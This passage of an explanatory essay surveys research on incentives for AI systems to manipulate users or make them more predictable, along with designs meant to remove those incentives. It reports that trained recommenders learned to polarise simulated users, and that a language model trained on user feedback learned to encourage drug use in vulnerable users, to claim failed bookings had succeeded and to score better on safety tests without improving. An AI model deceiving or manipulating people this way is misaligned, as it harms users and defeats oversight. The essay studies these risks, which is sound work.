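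Suppose nightly reminders lower the assistant's score by 0.5 a day. After ten days, they turn the person who accepts a random 55% of plans into the predictable one, with whom the assistant scores 7.5 a day before that deduction. A planner that models acceptance as fixed at 55% expects 5 a day with reminders and 5.5 without, so it finds no gain in sending them, however far ahead it plans. A planner that models the effect correctly would send them if it planned at least 14 days ahead, because its 14-day total would be 78 with reminders and 77 without.

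Training can favor versions that produce this gain even if no planner calculates it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the assistant for a month and keeps the highest earners. All of them treat acceptance as fixed, but a few send reminders because of a random difference in their settings. Those few earn 190 each and the others earn 165, so the developer keeps the ones that send reminders. In a ten-day test, the versions with reminders would have earned 50 and the others 55, so the developer would have dropped the reminders. The length of the test can therefore matter more than how far ahead any version plans.

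A system has a shaping incentive that can affect its behaviour if three conditions hold: its actions can change how the person responds, the change produces a net gain in its score, and its planning or training takes that gain into account.

### Control incentives in causal diagrams

Causal influence diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues used to study the value of information, can also show where such incentives may arise. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its payoff and other variables, and arrows for direct causal effects. In a diagram of the assistant, one arrow runs from the reminders to the person's habits and another from the habits to the payoff.

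Everitt and colleagues originally said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could gain by being able to set that variable to any value. This definition includes variables the agent cannot affect. For example, an assistant might gain if its user had grown up more adventurous, but it cannot change the user's upbringing. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) identified this as a shortcoming and proposed a narrower definition.

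The narrower version is the instrumental control incentive, which *Agent Incentives* defines formally. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the agent's payoff if the variable $X$ took the value it would have under decision $d$, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. An incentive to control $X$ exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ makes a difference to the expected payoff, given what the agent observes ($o$):

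$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o]$$

A diagram is compatible with such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the payoff. If a system recommends posts to maximise clicks, a chain runs from its choice of posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks. No such chain runs through the user's earlier opinions, because the posts can't change them. The system might show posts that provoke strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

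The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. It also represents the analyst's model of the world, which may differ from the planner's.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when training makes a learner pursue gains of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. For example, a news recommender may drive some readers away, and if those readers were hard to predict, its accuracy improves.

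Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. They call a present incentive "revealed" if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Because a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or too little training, they designed two very simple tests in which a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

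In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both average zero, so the intended prediction is 0 for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the variance of $y_1$ falls to zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on $y_2$. If the variance of $y_1$ is otherwise 1, it also lowers the average squared error on $y_1$ by 1 on the next step. Like the assistant that accepts extra loss while a habit forms, the learner does worse now to make its later data easier to predict.

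The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step but reduces the next step's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to optimise only its current reward, so it passes the test only if it defects.

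Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the learners often failed, although each was still trained to optimise only the current step. More frequent replacements also made failure more common.

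Selection over a longer period is part of the explanation. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with another outer layer of training, which scored learners on their total reward over a set number of steps, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. They explain this with an example of five cooperating learners, one of which starts to defect. The defector gets a reward of 0.5, so the procedure copies it over a cooperator. On the next step, the copy gets 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector gets −0.5. The procedure then replaces the original defector with the copy, so defection does not spread.

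A correlation between successive actions can also produce cooperation without any outer layer. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. It tends to repeat its previous action, which makes cooperation look better than it is for the current step. In three of five runs, the Q-learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, and in another set of 30 runs, ten failed the test. These failures occurred only when the learner was artificially started with a made-up memory of a defection that went badly and with its previous action set to "cooperate". Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect.

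Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner's sacrifice benefits a different learner. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. But with only ten learners and a comparison after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Their last experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and they became more likely to return if the article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would choose. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type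 of user usually dominated.

Better predictors might cause more change just because they are more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training was associated with more change only at accuracies above 60%, and with less change at low accuracies. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable for this environment because copies of the environment develop different users, and a learner that is right for one copy may be wrong for another.

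The researchers built users' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change. But it shows that a different training procedure can increase how much the simulated users change, even when the measure of success stays the same.

### Influence and the planning horizon

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the suggestion that designers should keep systems myopic to avoid such incentives. They define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. Let $c_t$ be the person's state of mind on day $t$, including the preferences and beliefs by which they judge the system's actions. A policy $\pi$ influences the person over $H$ days if

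$$P(c_0,\dots,c_{H-1}\mid\pi) \;\neq\; P(c_0,\dots,c_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never acting. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

This definition covers more than instrumental control incentives. If the best policy is to propose a bold plan every day, and this gradually makes the person tired of bold plans, the policy counts as influencing them even though the assistant gains nothing from their tiredness. The definition also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from a good teacher's help.

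Carroll and colleagues find that planning further ahead can strengthen or weaken a system's incentive to influence a person. In one example, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The first step gives a reward of -100, because the user objects, but each later step gives +100, because the user now approves. The influence increases total reward only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back after switching. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if the long-run average reward afterward is higher than the best available without it.

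Clickbait, by contrast, attracts more clicks today but makes users trust the system less later, so a myopic system would choose it and one with a longer horizon would not. Shortening the horizon therefore can't remove every incentive for influence, and its effect has to be judged case by case.

### Agents rewarded for low surprise

Some researchers have deliberately rewarded agents for making their surroundings predictable. They were inspired by the free-energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that living things act to keep surprise low. Critics raise the "dark room" objection that if animals wanted to avoid surprise, they could find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders answer that surprise depends on what an animal expects, so an animal whose biology leads it to expect regular food would find the room more and more surprising as it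 grew hungry.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that receive a higher reward for more familiar situations. The reward for reaching a state $s_t$ is

$$r(s_t) \;=\; \log p_{t-1}(s_t)$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is a model fitted to the states the agent has already seen in the current episode. This reward is minus the log loss of that model. Without any other reward, the agents learned to play the video game Tetris, to avoid fireballs in a shooting game and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling over. Tetris suits the method because pieces pile up at random unless the player clears them. In a maze with enemies, the agents had to accept more surprise at first, by passing through doors in unfamiliar places, to reach a room the enemies couldn't enter.

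The defenders' answer to the dark room objection doesn't work for these agents, because they have no built-in expectations and come to expect whatever they get used to. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in an environment where little happens by itself, such agents may find trivial ways to avoid surprise. An assistant could do this by proposing the safe plan every day, so that it never has to predict how the person would answer a bold one. A designer could prevent this by giving the assistant a fixed expectation that the person will accept bold plans. But then every refusal would be a surprise, which the assistant might avoid by pressing the person to accept.

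Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, applied the method to simulated office workers. Their agent set energy prices for each hour of the day, and the workers shifted their energy use to cheaper hours. The agent's main reward was for reducing the building's energy costs. Arnold and colleagues added a smaller reward for days on which energy use resembled that of earlier days:

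$$r \;=\; r_{\text{energy}}+\alpha\, r_{\text{surprise}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.12$, energy use became more consistent from day to day, and the agent reached the same energy reward as an ordinary agent in about half as many training steps. With $\alpha = 0.25$ or more, the agent did worse than the ordinary agent, perhaps because it explored too little. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the extra reward had no noticeable effect.

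The agent made the workers more consistent by using their readiness to shift energy use in response to prices. It moved much of their consumption into the hours just before the expensive period. This saved the building money, but Arnold and colleagues note that the resulting peaks would harm the electricity grid if many buildings did the same. The simulation did not count that harm, so the agent had no incentive to avoid it.

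## Whether learning systems do make people more predictable

An incentive to make people predictable doesn't prove that any existing system acts on it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that social media algorithms already do. He argued that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". On his account, people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms push users towards the extremes. Some readers looked for evidence in online discussions. One accepted that an advanced system could do this, but suspected that existing algorithms gain far more from showing people what they already like.

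Russell's claim combines four statements:

- The system changes how people behave.
- The change raises the system's score.
- The score rises because people have become more predictable.
- Training produced the behaviour because of that gain.

An assistant's score can rise as a person becomes more predictable without the predictability causing the rise. If reminders lead a person to accept bold plans on 90% of days instead of 50%, with the days still random, the person becomes more predictable. But an assistant that made no forecasts and proposed the bold plan every day would gain just as much, because the gain comes from the person accepting more often. Predictability causes the gain only if the assistant needs better forecasts to get it, as with the person who accepts every second plan.

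### Changing what people choose

Experiments with real people leave little doubt that a learning system can change their choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, using data from 484 earlier participants. They then used this network as a simulated person to train a second network, the adversary, which was rewarded whenever the simulated person made a choice the researchers had picked in advance.

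In the game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not steer people toward the target square by rewarding it more often. It learned to place the other square's rewards in rounds when the person would probably choose the target and never see them. When 157 new participants played, they chose the target 70% of the time.

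Choices split 70–30 are slightly easier to predict than choices split evenly, with an entropy of 0.88 bits instead of 1. But in a second game, successful steering made people harder to predict. People had to press a key when a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols, and it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. A forecaster who always expected a correct response would have been right 96.7% of the time instead of 97.3%.

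In a third game, people invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. A version trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, and returned nothing in the last round. A version trained to equalise earnings returned more and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

These adversaries exploited regularities that people already had. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm against their simulated person, it induced the target choice only 58% of the time. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small neural networks to behaviour in the same kinds of task as the first two games. They found that people's earlier behaviour predicted how far an adversary could steer them, with a correlation of magnitude 0.60, and that 36% of people resisted. A system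 could use such a forecast to choose whom to steer without making anyone more predictable.

Language models can also influence decisions through conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI. Manipulative AIs shifted people's choices, and an AI with a simple manipulative goal could be as effective as one with established psychological strategies. *Learning to Lie* describes an assistant that learned how three human teammates' trust in it changed during a trivia game, then used this to make the team do worse.

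### How much persuasion can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. The AI moved it 4.6 points further. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to charity.

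The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It is less clear whether tailoring arguments to the individual helps. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which tailored messages were significantly more persuasive and another in which tailoring had only small effects. An AI may therefore persuade people without being good at predicting them individually.

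Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to discuss the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own chances to raise it. They built an assistant for everyday tasks and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

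The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of \$1,500 a month, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunities. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested conversation topics to create more, but 40% of the covert group still never had a conversation in which basic income came up.

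This result may not carry over to an assistant that raises its own subject every evening, or to a feed that decides what people see, because those systems don't have to wait for the user to bring up a subject. But it suggests that a system's influence in ordinary use can be much smaller than a laboratory conversation implies.

Both experiments measured the power to change opinions, which is different from making people predictable. Suppose a person accepts 80% of bold plans, and an AI's arguments lower that by 21 points to 59%. The entropy of their answers rises from 0.72 to 0.98 bits, so they become harder to predict. Raising the rate from 59% to 80% would make them easier to predict by the same amount. Velez and colleagues' chatbots argued against people's existing views, so where they succeeded, earlier answers predicted later ones less well.

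### Training that finds profitable changes

The persuasion experiments tested AI that had been told to persuade. Russell's claim is about systems that learn on their own to influence people because doing so raises their score. Simulations show that this can happen.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) trained a recommender to maximise clicks across 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left to strongly right, and the "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in one way to change these users. Posts from the opposing side made them more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

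The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first tested posts to find out which side the user was on, then mostly showed posts from the opposing side, and finally switched to the user's own side. At first, each right-wing post shown to the strong-left user lowered expected clicks by 0.3. If that user reached the limit, each later left-wing post would get 0.35 more expected clicks than before. For the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, the recommender followed the user's initial tastes. It also used the three-stage strategy on users it had not been trained on.

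The gain from this strategy was modest. A simpler strategy, which recommended posts at random for the first ten turns and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar totals. Even so, the system learned the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training.

The simulation rewarded clicks, and more clicks do not always mean more predictability. The "moderate left" user initially clicked on 30% of left-wing posts. Raising that to 50% would bring in more clicks but make each response less predictable, increasing its entropy from 0.88 bits to 1. The click rate would have to rise above 70% for this user's responses to left-wing posts to become more predictable than they were at the start.

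Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found similar behaviour in a language model. They repeatedly trained Llama 3, a small model from Meta, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. When all users gave ratings that the model could exploit, it soon learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also learned to respond to failed ticket bookings by claiming that they had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip.

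Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their personality and encouraged only them, while treating other users appropriately. It had learned to give each user the reply they would reward. Each conversation consisted of a single reply, so the model could not gain from any later change in the user.

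In another setting, the model did get higher ratings by changing users' decisions. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model's advice affected their choice. The researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience and give higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks and greatly increased the share who went ahead. Adding safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

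The simulations are good evidence that training can select for influence when influence raises reward, but much weaker evidence about how often influencing real people would raise it, because the researchers decided how users would react. Williams and colleagues rewarded approval rather than predictability, so a user who approves of everything is predictable only as a side effect.

### Gains from predictability itself

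Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, came closer to Russell's claim by simulating users who are more predictable with some tastes than with others. The users followed the noisily rational model, in which a higher $\beta$ means users choose their preferred option more consistently. Their tastes were directions on a circle. All users started near 130°, and $\beta$ had peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°.

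Suppose one of two equally common posts is worth 1 more to a user than the other. The user picks the better post 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 98% of the time if $\beta$ is 4. The entropy of the choice falls from 0.84 to 0.13 bits, and engagement rises because the user picks that post more often. A recommender can therefore gain by moving users towards tastes with a high $\beta$.

Carroll and colleagues compared a myopic recommender, which considered only the next choice, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten choices. The long-term recommender concentrated users' tastes in one region, and the myopic one moved them in the same direction but less strongly. A change in users' tastes therefore does not by itself show that training selected a system for its long-term effects.

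They also tested a penalty for unwanted changes. If $x_t$ is the item a user chooses and $u_t$ their current tastes, engagement is $u_t^\top x_t$. The penalised recommender instead maximises the expected value of

$$u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t$$

added up over all the choices. Here $u_0$ stands for the user's initial tastes and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. The second and third terms reward the system for choices that the user would also have valued with those tastes.

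| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up with choices their original selves would not have valued. The penalty reversed this and reduced engagement by about 30%.

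A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past recommendations and choices. The network could simulate users' reactions to a new recommender before anyone deployed it. Its estimates ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty in the right order, but were too favorable to the one without it. The method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and the penalty can discourage harmless changes in taste, such as a new interest that random recommendations would not have produced.

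Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on an incentive to change preferences. Their results show that a recommender can exploit a link between tastes and predictability if one exists. The study doesn't test Russell's premise that people with extreme political views are more predictable.

Robotics provides the most direct test of shaping for predictability. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, trained agents to work with or against partners whose strategies could change from one round to the next. The agent could not see the partner's strategy, so it learned to estimate it. Its reward combined the task reward with a penalty for changes in the partner's estimated strategy $z$:

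$$R \;=\; (1-w)\,R_{\text{task}} - w\,d(z_j, z_{j-1})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the strategies in rounds $j-1$ and $j$, and $w$ is the weight on stability. In one simulated game, the agent tried to get close to a partner hidden somewhere on a circle. The partner stayed in place for the next round if the agent finished outside the circle, and moved if the agent finished inside. The agent learned to finish outside, which made the partner's next position predictable. In a driving game, it learned to overtake on the left early enough for the slower car to settle into moving right, and it was the only agent tested that avoided all collisions.

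Wang and colleagues also trained an "oracle" agent that could see the partner's true strategy. In the circle game with three positions and in a task with a robot arm, the oracle did about as well as the stabilising agent without needing to stabilise the partner. This is good evidence that stabilising helped by making the partner easier to predict.

In these tests, agents benefited from a more predictable partner, but those trained only on the task, without the stability reward, mostly did not learn to stabilise their partners. In a communication game, one such agent began to do so after about 1,250 rounds, but its task reward fell and it stopped. The agent with the stability reward started stabilising its partner after about 250 rounds and later did much better at the task.

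The measure of stability is also narrower than predictability. If the strategies are "accept" and "decline", a person who alternates between them each day would trigger the penalty every day, although a suitable model could predict that person perfectly. An agent trained this way might therefore disrupt a regular habit to get the same answer every day.

All the partners in Wang and colleagues' experiments followed scripts. Related methods don't reward stability. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) describes a robot arm that learned to influence its opponent's strategy in a real game of air hockey, but the opponent was another robot. *RILI* (2022) extends the approach to partners who differ in how they respond to influence.

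There is some evidence that showing real people a forecast can make it more accurate. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of film ratings, cites a 2013 experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues in which showing people a predicted rating moved their own rating towards it. For example, someone who would have given a film two stars might give it three after seeing a forecast of four, which would halve the error. This makes people's ratings more predictable, but it can happen even if training did not select for it. The effect is also on the ratings people report, and they may not enjoy the film any more than before.

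### What real recommender systems have shown

Field experiments show that recommendations can change what people consume, but not always in the same way. In a 2020 Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues, cited in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), personalised podcast recommendations increased listening and made each person's listening less varied, but increased variety across all users. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports the reverse for simulated shoppers, with most of the recommenders tested leading individuals to explore more while reducing variety across the group.

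A person with less varied habits is often easier to predict, so the Spotify result fits Russell's claim better than the simulation does. But people may listen to fewer kinds of podcast because the app shows them fewer kinds. Their tastes could be the same as before, and their old habits might return if the recommendations changed.

Users can also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) cites large surveys showing that people use recommenders strategically, and it models users who skip some posts to keep their opinions from drifting. It also draws on the idea from psychology that people tend to return to their usual state after a temporary change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) applies a similar model to recommenders that use people's social networks. If real users behave this way, a system may have to keep influencing them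 to keep the benefit.

A platform's forecasts can also improve without any user changing, if the less predictable users leave. Suppose half of an assistant's users accept 90% of bold plans and the other half accept a random 50%. With the best possible forecasts, the average log loss is 0.73 bits. If the less predictable half leaves, the loss falls to 0.47 bits. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender could benefit this way too.

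Better data can have the same effect, as when the sleep tracker improved the assistant's forecasts of a person whose behavior hadn't changed. If a company rewards clicks or approval, users may become more predictable only because they click or approve more often. Rising forecast accuracy fits all of these explanations as well as Russell's.

A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. A platform could assign new users at random to its normal recommender or to a feed that doesn't adapt to them. Some months later, researchers could offer both groups the same new choices, including people who had left the platform, and train a fresh predictor for each group on equal amounts of data. If the predictor for the recommender group had a lower log loss, the recommender would have made people more predictable. Differences in the choices shown couldn't explain the result, because both groups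 would see the same ones, and following up the people who left would rule out self-selection.

Researchers already have tools for part of this measurement. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews methods that use the entropy of people's past choices to estimate the best accuracy any predictor could reach. This limit is harder to estimate for people's choices on recommender platforms than for their movements, because a platform may offer hundreds of millions of items and users keep finding new ones. The traditional method systematically overestimates predictability, and a newer version gives more realistic limits.

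Even a positive result would not show that training had selected the recommender for this effect. To show that, researchers would have to compare it with an otherwise similar system whose training gave no credit for later changes in users. Many recommenders are myopic, although companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later experiments described here measure opinions, choices and variety, and none shows that a deployed system learned to make its users more predictable because that improved its score.

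## Designs meant to remove the incentive to shape people

Researchers have tried to remove the incentive to shape people by cutting one of three things: the effect of a system's output on the person, the reward for that effect, or the system's freedom to choose among outputs. Most of these designs are for predictors, which can be useful without trying to change anyone. Planners are harder to fix because they have to act on people to be useful.

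### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and this one answers as if it expected nobody to read what it says. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism. Occasionally, a separate device erases the answer before any user sees it. The designer scores the oracle only on those occasions. If $e$ is 1 when the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise, the score for a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y$ is

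$$e\cdot S(p,y)$$

where $S$ is any score that rewards accurate probabilities, such as minus the log loss. On every occasion that counts, the answer had no readers and so could not influence the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by stating the true probability for a world in which nobody reads the answer.

This is useful for warnings. People who ask about future risks want to prevent them, so they want forecasts that stop being true once someone acts on them. An oracle scored on answers that people read would have an incentive to give self-fulfilling ones.

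The method scores only the answers that the device erases, so the user never sees them. If the device erases 5% of answers, an oracle that makes one forecast a day gets about 18 scored answers a year. The remaining answers may also be wrong for the people who read them. Suppose a person accepts 60% of bold plans when they hear no forecast, and accepts with probability $0.9-0.6p$ after hearing a forecast of $p$. The oracle forecasts 60%, but a person who hears this accepts with probability 54%. Heitzig objects that anyone reading the answer knows that its premise, that nobody reads it, is false, so it describes a world they are not in. The objection is strong when the reader wants to know what will happen next, but weaker for warnings, where the reader wants to know what would happen if nobody reacted.

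The oracle's other answers can also interfere with scoring. In the online discussion of *Oracle paper*, commenters considered a user, Alice, who asks again after the device erases her first answer. She reads the second answer, which may influence the outcome used to score the first. One commenter suggested making the oracle assume that all its future answers would be ignored. Someone replied that its answers would then describe a very unlikely world in which Alice keeps asking, never gets an answer, and probably acts very frustrated.

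A commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* pointed out that the oracle's goal must cover only the current question. Otherwise it could use the answers people do read to make an unpredictable person more predictable, and then benefit on the days when the device erases its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer can't contain a persuasive argument, but it can still be self-fulfilling.

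### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster can also avoid influencing its own target by forecasting the outcome of each action the reader might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. But the forecaster can give a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The policymakers then choose distancing, there is no outbreak, and both forecasts are correct.

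This works if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action. Boeken and colleagues prove that when a designer knows only the causal diagram, a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. The condition is plausible for a health ministry, but less so for an assistant that forecasts its user's own answer. A user who hears "if I propose the bold plan, you will probably accept" may react to the forecast itself. Making the forecast conditional on the user's answer too would leave the assistant nothing to forecast.

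Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to steer people. Suppose a person chooses between two plans, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%, and picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, its average squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the better plan has a 20% chance, the person picks the worse one, and the error falls to about 0.19 because that plan's result is easier to predict. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the better plan. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general.

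One proposed remedy is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the person's choice turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. If success is worth 1 and the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the squared error, an honest forecaster receives 0.65 on average and one that steers the person receives 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so that no gain in accuracy can make up for a worse choice. The designer also has to put a value on every outcome. And because the forecaster's reward now depends on the person's results, it may have a reason to influence the person in other ways.

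### Predictors that compete

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids valuing outcomes by using at least two predictors and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two predictors, the score of the first is

$$S_1 \;=\; s(p_1,y)-s(p_2,y)$$

where $s$ is an ordinary accuracy score for the chosen action. Steering the person towards an easier prediction helps both predictors equally, so the gain cancels out.

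Suppose both predictors claim that the better plan has a 20% chance of success. If one of them instead reports the true 50%, and the person uses the more favourable forecast for each plan, the person chooses the better plan. The honest predictor's average squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one wins by 0.09. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the person always takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and that both predictors are honest about that action. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this.

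Hudson's main example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The most accurate single forecast for these patients is exactly 70%. At that forecast, they don't get the care, which leads to the highest mortality. A lone predictor giving conditional forecasts does best by reporting a 90% risk without extra care and a higher risk with it, which makes the care look harmful. A competitor could gain by reporting the true 20%.

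Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the model's accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving, whereas both kept rising with competition. Competition also removed much of the influence from a model that had already learned to steer the choice.

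The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, although the simulation also worked when their forecasts differed slightly. The list of actions also has to be detailed. For example, if a diner asks only about restaurants, a predictor can still influence which dish they order, perhaps by forecasting that they won't enjoy the expensive ones.

### Removing the person's randomness from the score

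Log loss rewards shaping because it includes the entropy of the person's behaviour. Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the divergence of the forecast from that behaviour. A correct forecast has a divergence of zero both before and after the nightly reminders create a habit, so the predictor gains nothing from the habit.

The designer doesn't know the true probabilities and has to estimate the divergence from repeated outcomes. For squared error, suppose the assistant makes the same forecast $f$ on $n$ days and the person accepts on a share $\hat p$ of them. The estimate is

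$$\hat D \;=\; (\hat p-f)^2-\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The last term corrects for chance variation in $\hat p$. The estimate is right on average for any $n$ of at least 2, but only if the days are independent. With a forecast of 50% over ten days, the estimate averages 0 for a person who decides by coin toss, but is always −0.028 for a person who accepts every second plan. Because lower scores are better, a predictor scored this way could still gain slightly by making the person alternate. The score also gives no reason to prefer one self-fulfilling forecast over another, because each has a divergence of zero.

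### Myopic training

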